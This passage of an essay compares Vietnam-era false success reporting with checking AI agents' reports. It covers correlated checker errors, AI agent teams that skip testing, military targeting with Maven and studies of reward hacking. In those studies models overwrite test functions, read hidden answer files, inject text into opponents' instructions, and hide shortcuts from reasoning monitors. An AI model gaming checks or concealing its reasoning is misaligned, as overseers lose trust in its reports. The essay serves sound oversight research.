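An organisation that can't spare 1,400 hours for people to read the reports might have AI models check them instead. If each model wrongly accepted a fifth of the false reports, and their mistakes were independent, two models would both accept only 4% of them, or 16 of the 400. With a third model, all three would accept only about 3.

Asking the same model again does not provide that independence. In an experiment in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not help the worst-represented group of voters.

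Two copies of a model also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 6,000 short missions in which one copy of a small Mistral model handed its work to another, and a program scored both. The first copy failed 39.4% of the missions and the second 37.2%. If these failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

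Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first copy makes the second copy's task harder. But in another arrangement, two copies received the mission separately and never saw each other's output. When at least one failed, both failed in 83–85% of cases. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap but didn't eliminate it, and choosing that model from a different company didn't consistently reduce it further.

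Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so people share errors too, though less. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and a panel might do better on claims with clearer answers.

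Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The table applies it to the 400 false reports. The first correlation is zero, and the next two are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from different families and from the same family. Those averages come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so correlations between written verdicts could differ.

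| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | False reports that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.26 (different families) | 33 |
| 20% | 0.36 (same family) | 39 |
| 20% | 1 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.36 (same family) | 17 |

Switching to a checker from another family lets through six fewer false reports, while halving both checkers' error rates lets through 22 fewer. Gorbett and colleagues also found that family had a weak effect. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. More accurate checkers may have somewhat more correlated errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

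Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two checkers both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they have made a mistake together. In the models' direct answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct answers would have been.

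### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Large jobs often go to teams of AI agents, which adds another way for a failure to go unnoticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine that used the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who could not message one another.

One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both on the test data, because treating only the 27 patients needed for the first goal would have cost about $1,445 a patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the AI agents would sacrifice, and scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. A second job was to recommend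 news articles, with a limit on misinformation and a competing target for views.

Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
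| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The team did worse with every model, but the size of the gap on one job did not predict the gap on the other. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. Testing only a single copy of it, or only a team on the news job, would not have revealed the 59-point gap on sepsis.

The main explanation on the sepsis job was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When they saw it miss patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents signed off without comment. Averaged over the models, teams caught 24 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank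 to 4 points. On the news job, the same behaviour explained only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed this behaviour rather than assigning it, so these figures are weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between teams and single agents.

Adding review did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each coder had a separate reviewer. A group chat gave uneven results. In the best arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on news.

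The experiment covers only Claude models, and it measured the programs that teams built rather than how often the teams lied about them. It still matters for counting false reports, because eight coders can each truthfully report a finished part of a program that nobody has tested as a whole, and an audit would find none of the eight reports false.

### Summaries of summaries

When AI agents produce thousands of reports, a person usually reads a summary that another model wrote. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what information survives repeated retelling. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations and asked it to pass on the important parts. They then gave the result to a fresh copy with the same instruction, continuing for 100 steps.

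The researchers tracked 26 facts and qualifications in the article, and an average of 8.8 survived. Names and the main story lasted, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. The chain ran to 100 retellings, far more than most organisations would use, but most of the loss occurred within the first 20. Across the five kinds of text studied, people remembered fewer facts from the retold versions than from the originals, but rated the retold versions as more credible and polished.

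Summarizing an honest report can make it misleading. If an AI agent writes that a repair "probably works, but I could only test it on a mock-up", a summary may mention the repair but leave out the doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for checkers, which may receive a fluent final answer without the uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look.

Errors can also go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Commonly, one AI agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs from one system, the record contained evidence against the error but the agents never used it, so more data would not have helped those runs.

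### Computers in Saigon

MACV also had too much information. By 1968 it had computers in Saigon, and clerks entered the hamlet ratings on punch cards, according to Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017). The hamlet system produced 90,000 pages for a single month. Reading them at one minute a page would have taken 1,500 hours, slightly longer than auditing all 8,400 reports in the illustration.

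The computers stored and sorted reports but did not make them more reliable. MACV's file on attacks against civilians, for example, came from South Vietnamese government reports that had passed through the National Police and an intelligence centre, according to the US National Archives' *Information About Records Relating to the Operations Analysis (OPSANAL) System*. Someone reading a printed total could not see what each office had left out.

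Automatic collection did not solve the problem either. American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supplies. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and says the enemy easily fooled the sensors. It also quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that armed forces brought in computers to handle a growing volume of information, which the computers then increased further.

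Moïse describes MACV's undercount of South Vietnamese combat deaths. More reports with the same omission would not have averaged out an error like this and would only have made the wrong figure look better established.

Unlike MACV's staff, today's commanders can have a language model read 90,000 pages and find contradictions that no human team would have time to look for. But if copies of the same model wrote the pages, it is likely to miss some of the errors they made.

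### A thousand targets in a day

The best-documented recent use of military AI at this speed was in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, through the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

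People could review a thousand targets a day, even though that is one every 86 seconds. It would take 14 people working 12-hour shifts at ten minutes a target, or one person working less than six hours at 20 seconds a target. Kane and Chaudhry cite the 20-second figure from a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, though the Israeli military disputes parts of that account. American doctrine requires a positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review, which would be hard to do properly even in ten minutes.

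The number of targets measures output, not how many targets were correct or what destroying them achieved. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were right. In tests in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, and human analysts did so 84% of the time. Maven's 40% error rate can't be applied to the 1,000 targets, because the tests took place two years earlier and measured object recognition, not the choice of targets after human review.

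A wrong identification is also different from a false success report. There is no public evidence that an AI system in the Iran campaign reported a failed strike as successful or a skipped check as completed. This is only mildly reassuring, because false reports would be hard to find without a record of which identifications were correct.

The strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, does not fill the gap. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings. People can rely too much on a system even when it misreports nothing.

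### Scoring plans by enemy losses

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) draws the comparison with Vietnam directly. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examined COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system in which a language model proposes battle plans, known as courses of action. A simulation then tests each plan, which gains 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and loses 10 when a friendly unit retreats or is lost. The system also counts casualties on each side.

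Gallitelli warns that counting enemy losses out of context could repeat the mistake of the body count. Suppose one plan destroys five enemy units and loses two friendly ones, for 30 points. Another goes around the enemy, seizes a bridge and destroys one unit without loss, for 20 points. The first plan scores higher, even if the second would end the battle sooner and spare a town. The scores also omit civilians' attitudes, the enemy's will to fight and the long-term consequences.

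This warns of the McNamara fallacy but gives no evidence of false reporting. The simulation counts the losses, so the model can't inflate them as an officer could. The score is also broader than a body count because it includes terrain and friendly losses. A human commander still chooses the plan.

Speed still makes the omissions more serious. A human staff usually has time to compare two or three plans, while COA-GPT can produce dozens from the same starting position. If a commander picks the highest-scoring plan among dozens, it is more likely to have scored well because of something the simulation got wrong or left out.

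## Choose the checks that carry over from Vietnam

American officials had several ways to discover that a reported success in Vietnam was false. Some of these checks worked, but others failed because the people being checked could block the results. An AI agent or its developer can sometimes block the results of a check too.

### Analysts outside the chain of command

On 22 October 1963 Thomas Hughes, director of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, sent Secretary of State Rusk a memorandum entitled "Statistics on the War Effort in South Vietnam Show Unfavorable Trends". According to its abstract, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had fallen since July, while attacks and other incidents had risen. The analysts thought the South Vietnamese government's military position might have been set back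 by six months to a year. They also warned that the statistics were neither fully trustworthy nor a fully satisfactory measure.

Moïse writes that McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure nothing of the kind happened again. In *INR'S Vietnam Study in Context*, Hughes recalls that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) recommended reprimanding the bureau's staff, if not firing them. Hughes kept his job until 1969.

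The memorandum was right. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials later discovered that the situation had been worse all along than reports indicated. By February 1964, MACV's own report for 1963 showed downward trends in almost every area.

The bureau had no great advantage in staff or data. Prados writes in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* that it had a single analyst for South Vietnam in the early years, and the memorandum used the sort of statistics that McNamara treated as authoritative. But the bureau issued its research memoranda on its own authority, with the director's signature, and sent them to officials across the government. The military could complain about a memorandum but could not block it.

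Hughes thinks the bureau's small size helped it survive, because the Pentagon could ignore it. Being easy to ignore is also a weakness, since an independent analyst can be right without changing anything. By December McNamara was admitting that the war was going badly, but the memorandum may not have persuaded him. *The Fall of 1963* cites newly available documents showing that he was not optimistic in private even that autumn. Hughes is defending his own bureau's record, but MACV's later figures support him on this memorandum.

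### The enemy-strength dispute of 1967

Four years later, intelligence analysts again had worse news than the command wanted. This time the command controlled the figure.

MACV published an estimate of total enemy strength, and parts of it were little better than invention. From January 1966 to October 1967, the estimate listed the same 39,175 "political" personnel (Communist Party members and administrators). By May 1967, MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to roughly double that category and raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change.

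The CIA had known that MACV's figures were too low and had been waiting for McChristian to correct them. At a series of conferences that summer, it pushed for higher ones. MACV's analysts, under pressure from their commanders, presented figures they believed were too low. Even the lowest figures they could argue for gave a total well over 400,000, when the total already given to the press was 297,000. McChristian's successor told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything above the published number.

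In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but dropped the militia and the political category from the total. The official total fell 20%, from 295,840 to 235,852, so anyone who compared September with October would have thought the enemy was shrinking. Westmoreland and his deputy, Abrams, had suggested leaving out the militia because they expected the media to react badly to a higher total, although one can defend excluding part-time militia from a count of fighting strength.

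The preference for a low total also affected the categories that remained. On 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it admitted the number had been 93,501, or 68% more. Moïse thinks officials might have taken warnings of the offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up.

A check fails when the party it checks can veto the result. In 1967 the CIA had a better estimate of enemy strength than MACV, but it lost the dispute because the change it wanted needed MACV's consent.

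An AI agent has such a veto if it can edit the tests that decide its reward, as the Qwen model did when it overwrote its own test function. Developers can remove that veto by locking the files, and Thaman's hardened environments show how much this can help. But the developer still has a veto of its own. A company that wants to release a model may also employ its testers, choose which runs to count and decide which results to publish. An outside tester solves this only if it can see the records and publish without permission; otherwise it is in the same position as the CIA at the summer conferences.

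### Weapons, bodies and files

Captured weapons are harder to fabricate than enemy deaths because someone can ask to see them. In the early 1960s, American officials compared the two sides' losses of both men and weapons, and Moïse considers the weapons figures much more reliable. During Operation Speedy Express, the Army reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. The gap gave the Army a reason to doubt the body count, but it did not show which reports were false.

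Surprise head counts by someone from outside the unit, an even simpler check, would have reduced the uncertainty about the South Vietnamese army's strength. Some commanders listed more men than were serving and kept the extra pay. Westmoreland estimated that these "ghost" soldiers might make up 10% of the official strength, and John Paul Vann, an American adviser, put it at 20%. On the official total of 643,000 for 1967, the two estimates differ by about 64,000 men.

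For an AI agent, the equivalent of a head count is to inspect the final state of the files or systems it worked on. If the agent reports that it changed 15 files, a program can compare all 15 with the saved originals in seconds. This will reveal any file the agent left unchanged, but not whether a change was bad.

Requiring strict evidence can also delay and misdate a count, as it did with American deaths in Vietnam. Moïse considers the weekly, monthly and annual figures for Americans killed in combat quite accurate. But the government was reluctant to declare a man dead without his body, so it often waited years, then recorded the death under the date of the declaration. The official figures therefore show 237 Americans killed by hostile action in 1973, when the real number was 19. A developer who counts only confirmed successes will similarly undercount at first, and will probably record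 some of the work in the wrong month.

### A record that someone can replay

Commanders in Vietnam could not rerun a battle to settle an argument about the body count, but an auditor can often rerun an AI agent's software work. The auditor restores the files as they were before the agent began, repeats its recorded commands, and applies a test that the agent never saw. If the result is disputed, a second auditor can do the same thing a year later.

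The record is useful only if the AI agent cannot write or edit it. Between March 1969 and May 1970 the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, and the military systematically falsified the mission records. The Pentagon repeatedly gave congressional committees figures on the bombing in Indochina that it later found inaccurate, and eventually assigned a major general to supervise studies of what American aircraft had really done.

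Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built tests around a record of this kind in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave language models text-based games such as Wordle and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts. Every action passed through a program outside the model's control that flagged any use of a shortcut, so no person or AI judge had to interpret what the model had done.

They tested 12 models on 21 games, in sessions of three games each. The table gives the share of sessions in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

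| Planted shortcut | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file containing the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Insert text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The average rate across the four shortcuts was 17.2%. A model's rate on one shortcut poorly predicted its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions but opened the hidden answer file in only 10%. Each model played each game in only five sessions, so small differences between models mean little.

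Most models also used shortcuts more often as the games got harder. In ten-game sessions of Wordle, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again, so an auditor who confirms one hack has good reason to check the rest of the session.

The automatic flag detects only the shortcuts that the researchers thought of, so a model that invented a different one would pass as honest. It also flags any model that reads the hidden answer file, even one that opened the file while looking around and then solved the puzzle properly.

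Replay becomes much less useful once an AI agent's actions have effects outside the computer. Repeating the commands might send a customer a second email or pay a second refund. An auditor can run them on a copy of the system instead, but that shows only what happens in the copy. If the agent reports that an air strike destroyed a radar station, the record may contain the order, the coordinates and the time without showing what was left standing. Someone would need a photograph or a visit to check that. Similarly, even an excellent log of American fire missions in Vietnam would not have shown who died in them.

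### Scores that carry no reward

Askonas argues that the body count would have remained a valuable measure of progress if MACV could somehow have collected it in total secrecy. Officers could not have padded a figure they didn't know about, and would have had no reason to send out extra patrols to raise it. The count went wrong in the field because the people who collected it were also evaluated on it.

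MACV probably could not have kept a body count secret from its units. The units did the counting, so a secret count would have required other observers on every battlefield. The units would also have learned of it once headquarters used it to promote someone.

A developer can come much closer to Askonas's secret count by keeping some tests out of training and hidden from the model. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used hidden data in this way to study seven AI agents, which had to write programs that made predictions from tables of data. Each agent could see its score on a public test and had to raise it, while the researchers kept a second test hidden. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public test.

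One of the tasks resembles predicting how much customers will spend. A customer's recorded features suggest $60, but this customer usually spends $90 for reasons the features don't capture. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up the customer's past average and answer $90. The lookup is useless on the hidden test, which contains only new customers. In a second task, the public test contained near-copies of the training examples. In the third, every answer was a coin flip, so any score reliably above 50% had to come from fitting the public answers.

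AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. On the first two tasks, the typical hacked program's prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.01 for the other programs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap confirms that they applied the definition consistently but is not independent evidence that they were right.

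Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also served as the judges, so the researchers checked whether each was lenient towards its own family and found no significant effect. They also had GLM-5.2, which was not among the tested agents, judge all 1,258 runs again, and it classified 59.5% as hacking.

These rates, like MACV's estimate of enemy strength, depend on what they include. Without the coin-flip task, the overall rate would be 77.5%. Leaving out the many runs in which Kimi recorded no experiments more than doubles its low rate, to 46.8%. Prasad and colleagues publish all of these figures, so readers can see how much each exclusion changes the result.

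Looking up a returning customer's average arguably isn't cheating, since a shop predicting its existing customers' spending would be foolish not to do it. In half of the runs, the researchers asked only for the best score and didn't mention validity, so some of the programs from those runs may reflect a reasonable reading of the request.

The other half of the runs are harder to excuse, because the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut, including the overlap between customers. The warning reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Prasad and colleagues also tried asking the agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. This made no difference, with hacking in 35 of 63 runs without the step and 40 of 71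 with it. In most of their hacked runs, six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem.

Warnings worked somewhat better elsewhere. In Roth and colleagues' games, forbidding hacking in the instructions reduced it in all five models tested this way, though no prohibition eliminated it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that on impossible tasks using a computer's graphical interface, a warning cut Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%. On impossible coding problems, the same notes show a warning lowering the rate for both models. A developer who adds a warning therefore has to measure its effect on the particular model and task, which requires a hidden test.

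Hidden tests become less reliable with use. If a developer uses one to choose between versions of a model, the score affects which version is kept, even though it never enters training. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance alone gives their hidden scores a standard deviation of about two points. The highest of the 20 scores will be nearly four points too high on average. Repeated scoring can also leak the answers. Prasad and colleagues cite an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by repeatedly querying the same hidden data.

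### Penalties for bad news

McNamara's response to the 1963 memorandum was mild compared with what happened to Hubert Humphrey. In February 1965, Vice President Humphrey sent President Johnson a private memorandum about Vietnam. According to Hughes, Humphrey was shut out of policy on the war for the rest of his first year in office because of it.

Other senior officials kept their doubts to confidential memoranda and supported the war in public. Hughes calls them "hawks by day and doves by night". Punishing dissent had done more to hide it than to reduce it. Because these officials didn't share their doubts with one another, they didn't know how many colleagues agreed, and the administration looked united even though it was full of sceptics.

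Google found a similar effect in a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then used words associated with hacking 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

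Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged progress by the model's reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement over that run while the problem was getting worse.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80.

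The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Giving up the shortcut might have meant failing the task, whereas leaving out a few words had no downside. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the part of training that applied the penalty, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which training on an imperfect check could have produced anyway. Google studied only a small run that was not part of any released model.

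A model's reasoning may become less useful to read even if nobody penalises it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs. Better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

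Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal there that accompanies reward hacking, and describes detectors that pick it up as the model works. Such a detector doesn't depend on what the model writes. A developer would still have to keep the detector's output out of the reward, since training against it could teach the model to hack without producing the signal.

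Developers can still penalise cheating if they identify it from the final state or the record of actions. A penalty is dangerous if the model can avoid it by keeping quiet. For the same reason, an honest report of failure has to score higher than a false report of success, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments when the reward for a confirmed bug was high enough.

### Judging a success report

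Someone who receives a success report from an AI agent can apply these checks in roughly the following order.

1. **Decide what counts as success before seeing the result, and which attempts belong in the total.** This takes an hour or two of discussion at the start. If the definition changes later, somebody has to recalculate the old totals too.
2. **Find out who could change or withhold the verdict.** That includes the AI agent, its developer and any manager who needs good news. Removing an agent's access to its tests can make some work slower, and an outside reviewer costs money.
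3. **Compare the claim with the final state of the files or systems.** For software this costs a little computing time. For a delivery, a repair or an air strike, it may require a photograph, a phone call or a visit.
4. **Find the test that the report relies on, and ask whether it covers the whole claim.** This needs a complete record that the agent could not edit, and perhaps ten minutes of a person's time for each report. Most organisations can afford it only for a random sample and for suspicious cases.
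5. **Score the work on a test that has never influenced training or the choice of model.** Someone has to write the test, keep it secret and replace it once people have used it to make decisions.
6. **When the agent admits a failure, finish or reassign the work without penalising the admission.** The reported success rate will look worse, and some poor work will go unpunished.

The third step usually saves the most labour. In the earlier example of easier tasks, AI agents produced 8,400 success reports, of which 400 were false. Suppose an automatic comparison with the final state catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. It flags 520 reports. At ten minutes each, a person can review these in about 87 hours, whereas reviewing all 8,400 would take 1,400 hours. About 40 of the 7,880 unflagged reports, or 0.5%, are false. If each comparison instead required a ten-minute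 phone call, the comparisons alone would take 1,400 hours.
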